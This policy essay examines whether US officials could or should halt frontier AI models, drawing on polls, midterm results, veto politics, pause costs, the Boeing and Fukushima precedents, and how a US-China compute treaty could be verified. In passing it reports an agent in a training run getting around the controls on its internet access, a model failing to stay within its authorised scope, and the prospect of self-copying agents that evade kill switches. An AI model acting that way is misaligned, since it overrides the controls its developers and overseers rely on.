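When people could choose to slow AI down, only 30% wanted to stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults, reports that very few want AI stopped completely. The 68% support for the Sanders and Casar bill comes from a yes-or-no question about a package of measures, so it includes people who would have preferred something milder.

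Halting one model after it fails a test would probably be more popular than a general stop. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that voters chose mandatory standards over every alternative offered. The institute campaigns for a cautious approach, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion. The question closest to a stop power was in an older AI Policy Institute poll, where 64% supported an emergency capacity to shut down the riskiest AI research and 16% opposed it.

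Voters are less sure who should hold this power. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a December 2025 poll in which 28% wanted the industry to oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Pointer's (2026) *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* reports that 39% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI better. Many people who favour a halt might therefore object to the official who ordered it.

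### What the midterms changed

The November elections showed that voters will restrict AI-related construction when they get the chance. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that they approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centre construction. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the measures were in Ohio and that the restrictions ranged from outright bans to rules on approval and zoning.

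Their reasons had little to do with dangerous agents. In The Conversation's survey of 1,000 adults, 28% mentioned harm to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water, while 13% broadly distrusted AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters but not the most important issue. A legislator could satisfy many of these voters by keeping their electricity bills down, without halting any AI model.

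The new Democratic majorities could pass an AI bill more easily than they could override a veto. To pass it, they would need about four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end debate, which Wiblin thinks is probably possible. To override a veto, they would need a quarter of Republican senators and about 18% of House Republicans.

Trump has given little sign that he would sign a binding rule. He argues that slowing down would help China, and he has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. His 2024 voters were divided in the Politico poll, with 44% favouring a pause and 40% favouring continuing. But in response to a separate question, nearly half said the United States should not fall behind other countries even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Republican legislators would therefore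 take a political risk by opposing him on this issue.

Congress can act without overriding a veto, though not by halting a model directly. Wiblin suggests adding money for CAISI (now called CAISSI) to the annual defence bill, which is hard for a president to veto. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that committees will use hearings and subpoenas to examine how companies test their models. If a company had to disclose an alarming test result under oath, an administration might find it hard to justify not acting.

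A president can also oppose binding rules and still stop something. The Trump administration held back GPT-5.6 by request, and in May 2025 Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials wrote a new policy. He seems to object more to limits on his discretion and to losing ground to China than to halts themselves. His successor might not be more willing to halt AI. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that potential Democratic candidates for 2028 mostly avoided questions about Sanders's proposed pause.

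### What the companies' own stops have cost

After its two-week training pause in August 2026, OpenAI announced a wider one in late September, covering other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in a training run had got around the controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Pointer notes that OpenAI also postponed its stock market listing, but does not connect the two decisions.

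The direct cost of a short pause may be fairly small. If a developer left 100,000 chips idle for two weeks, and each chip cost $2 an hour, it would lose about $67 million. It could lose less by using the chips for safety research or to serve customers. OpenAI kept selling its existing models during its pauses, so they show very little about what it would cost to withdraw a model that businesses already use. A long halt can be expensive when a product is already on sale. In January 2020, Boeing estimated that the grounding of the MAX would cost it more than $18 billion.

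The bigger problem for an AI developer that pauses is losing ground to competitors. Mother Jones pointed out that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had not announced a similar one. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told the magazine that it is very difficult for a company to stop progress on its own.

Anthropic had already changed its policy for this reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that a new version dropped the pledge and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that follows the new policy is least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is also when developers have the most reason to cut corners.

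Anthropic's change is, on balance, evidence for a law. A rule that binds every American developer removes the advantage a developer would gain by refusing to stop, at least within the country. The companies can't easily make such a rule themselves, because a pact between competitors to delay their products could violate antitrust law.

### Economic dependence

Regulators could ground the MAX without stopping air travel because airlines had only 387 of them and could fly other aircraft. Japan, by contrast, got nearly 30% of its electricity from nuclear reactors before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. That May, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked a power company to close its Hamaoka plant. He had no legal power to order this, but the company complied. Other reactors closed for routine inspections and did not reopen, so by May 2012 none was running. In June, the government approved restarting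 two reactors because it feared a summer power shortage around Osaka, and both restarted in July.

Japan's experience suggests that dependence on a technology may not prevent a halt after a disaster, but makes the halt harder to sustain. A government that halted a single AI model would be closer to the FAA's position, because customers could switch to another model. It would be closer to Japan's if it halted every model above a threshold, including those already in use.

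Part of the American dependence is financial. After the midterms, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans on new data centres could affect about 45% of the planned growth in US capacity, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. The day after the vote, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, fell by about 9%, and Japan's main stock index fell by more than 4%, though other news may have contributed. An official considering a halt would still have to expect complaints from people whose savings are in such companies.

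Ordinary users may be less attached to AI than investors are. The Pulse of NH reports that in a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 50% of Americans said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Resistance to a halt will probably grow as more people rely on agents for work.

### Whether officials believe the evidence

Two officials can see the same test result and reach opposite decisions. Suppose a result is ten times as likely from a dangerous agent as from a safe one. An official who initially put the chance of danger at 1% should now put it at about 9%. An official who thinks the warnings are mostly a hoax and started at 0.1% should now put it at about 1%. If the threshold for a halt is 3.8%, as in the earlier cost example, only the first official would order one.

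Much of the evidence about AI's dangers comes from AI companies, and 74% of the people Quinnipiac interviewed had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Some people suspect the companies of exaggerating the dangers to make their products seem powerful, while others think they are hiding the worst results. The FAA did not rely on Boeing's evidence alone when it grounded the 737 MAX, and an AI regulator would also need evidence from other sources.

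The government also needs people who can interpret the information it receives. According to Mother Jones, Dean Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the administration had any frontier AI experience. Ball joined OpenAI soon afterwards, which illustrates how hard it is to keep such people in government. A Secretary without expert staff would have to trust either the developer or its critics.

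### Rivalry with China

Trump told reporters in July that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", according to Mother Jones. The magazine argues that winning would not help much if the winner's AI developed goals of its own.

An example with invented figures shows why both arguments have some force. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20% if the United States and China both continue, 15% if only China continues, and 2% if both stop. By stopping alone, the United States would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points but give up its lead. If both stopped, the risk would fall by 18 points and neither would gain on the other. Someone who accepts these figures could reasonably oppose a unilateral halt and still strongly favor a reciprocal one.

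Voters' answers on China also depend on the question. CBS News found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. But when Fox News made people choose, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead. In a 2024 AI Policy Institute poll reported by Time, half of voters wanted to use the American lead to enforce safety restrictions on every country, while 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible.

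The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Reuters and Axios reported that another exchange was due by November. The incident channel could help if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank, because officials could explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But exchanging information about incidents does not limit what either country may train.

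### What a reciprocal limit would need

A limit on large training runs would probably be the easiest to verify. Each country would declare its data centres and the number of advanced chips in them, and inspectors would check those numbers against sales records. The chips could also keep tamper-resistant logs, as the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights it was working on, and inspectors could later test whether it matched the developer's declared training run.

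Inspectors could check logs from a random sample of chips instead of reading every log. If a secret training run used 20,000 of a million declared chips, or 2%, a sample of 150 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Sampling would miss undeclared chips, so this method depends on an accurate count.

Even a small error in the chip count could hide the secret run. At 40% of full speed, 50,000 Nvidia H200 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Diverting less than 6% of that number would be enough. The 50,000 chips would use roughly 70 megawatts, about as much as many ordinary data centres, so satellite images alone would not identify them.

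The United States has had trouble tracking chips even without a treaty. In November, the Commerce Department acted against Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of helping supply restricted chips to China. It also issued a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent such chips in other countries. A treaty would therefore have to cover data centres in those countries as well.

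Limits on agents would be much harder to verify than limits on training runs. An inspector would have to read an agent's logs to learn whether a company was using it to build its successor, and those logs would contain the company's most valuable secrets. Neither government is likely to give the other that access soon. They could start by limiting new training runs, but each would have to accept that the other might still be improving its existing agents.

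A treaty also does not need perfect verification. If inspectors would normally detect a secret training run within two months, and a country would need a year to gain a decisive advantage from it, the other side would have ten months to respond. Faster AI research would shorten that time, which is one reason to negotiate early.

### Whether to stop early

The main argument for an early halt is that a government can reverse it, but can't reverse some of the mistakes it might prevent. For example, nobody can recall model weights after strangers have copied them. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, told Mother Jones that agents able to copy themselves across the internet might be only months away, and that the kill switches in federal bills could not shut such agents down. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, wants a total moratorium on frontier research for similar reasons.

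A sceptic can reply that early evidence is weak, so most early halts will be mistakes. At the 3.8% threshold, officials would stop about 25 harmless systems for every dangerous one. The arithmetic could still justify this, but Congress might take away the power after several false alarms. Keeping early halts short and publishing the findings from each would help prevent that.

Waiting also makes a halt more expensive. If the cost of wrongly halting a system doubles each year from $2 billion, and a missed danger still costs $50 billion, the chance of danger that justifies a halt rises from 3.8% to about 24% in three years. A government would then tolerate about six times as much risk before halting, even if its evidence hadn't changed. However, agents used in more places can also do more damage. If the cost of a missed danger doubled each year too, the threshold would stay at 3.8%. Even then,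 officials may notice the businesses that depend on AI more readily than the danger.

The strongest argument against stopping is the loss of benefits. If a three-month halt delays a treatment that would save 10,000 lives a year, about 2,500 more people die. To save as many lives on average, the halt would have to reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks such disasters are likely would consider this a small reduction. The loss is smaller if researchers can keep using existing models while the government holds back a new one.

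Leading companies might gain from a halt, because a challenger's new model would have to wait while customers kept buying the models already on sale. A regulator could reduce this advantage by applying the same test to existing models, though withdrawing a model from businesses that rely on it would be much more disruptive than delaying a new one.

Officials might also use the power to reward friends and punish critics. In November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive, and the board did so. An administration that intervenes in the leadership of one technology company could plausibly use a halt to favour another. But the government can already hold a model back with a private request that no court reviews. A law with a published threshold, written reasons and a right of appeal would make favouritism easier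 to detect, provided Congress also banned such private requests.
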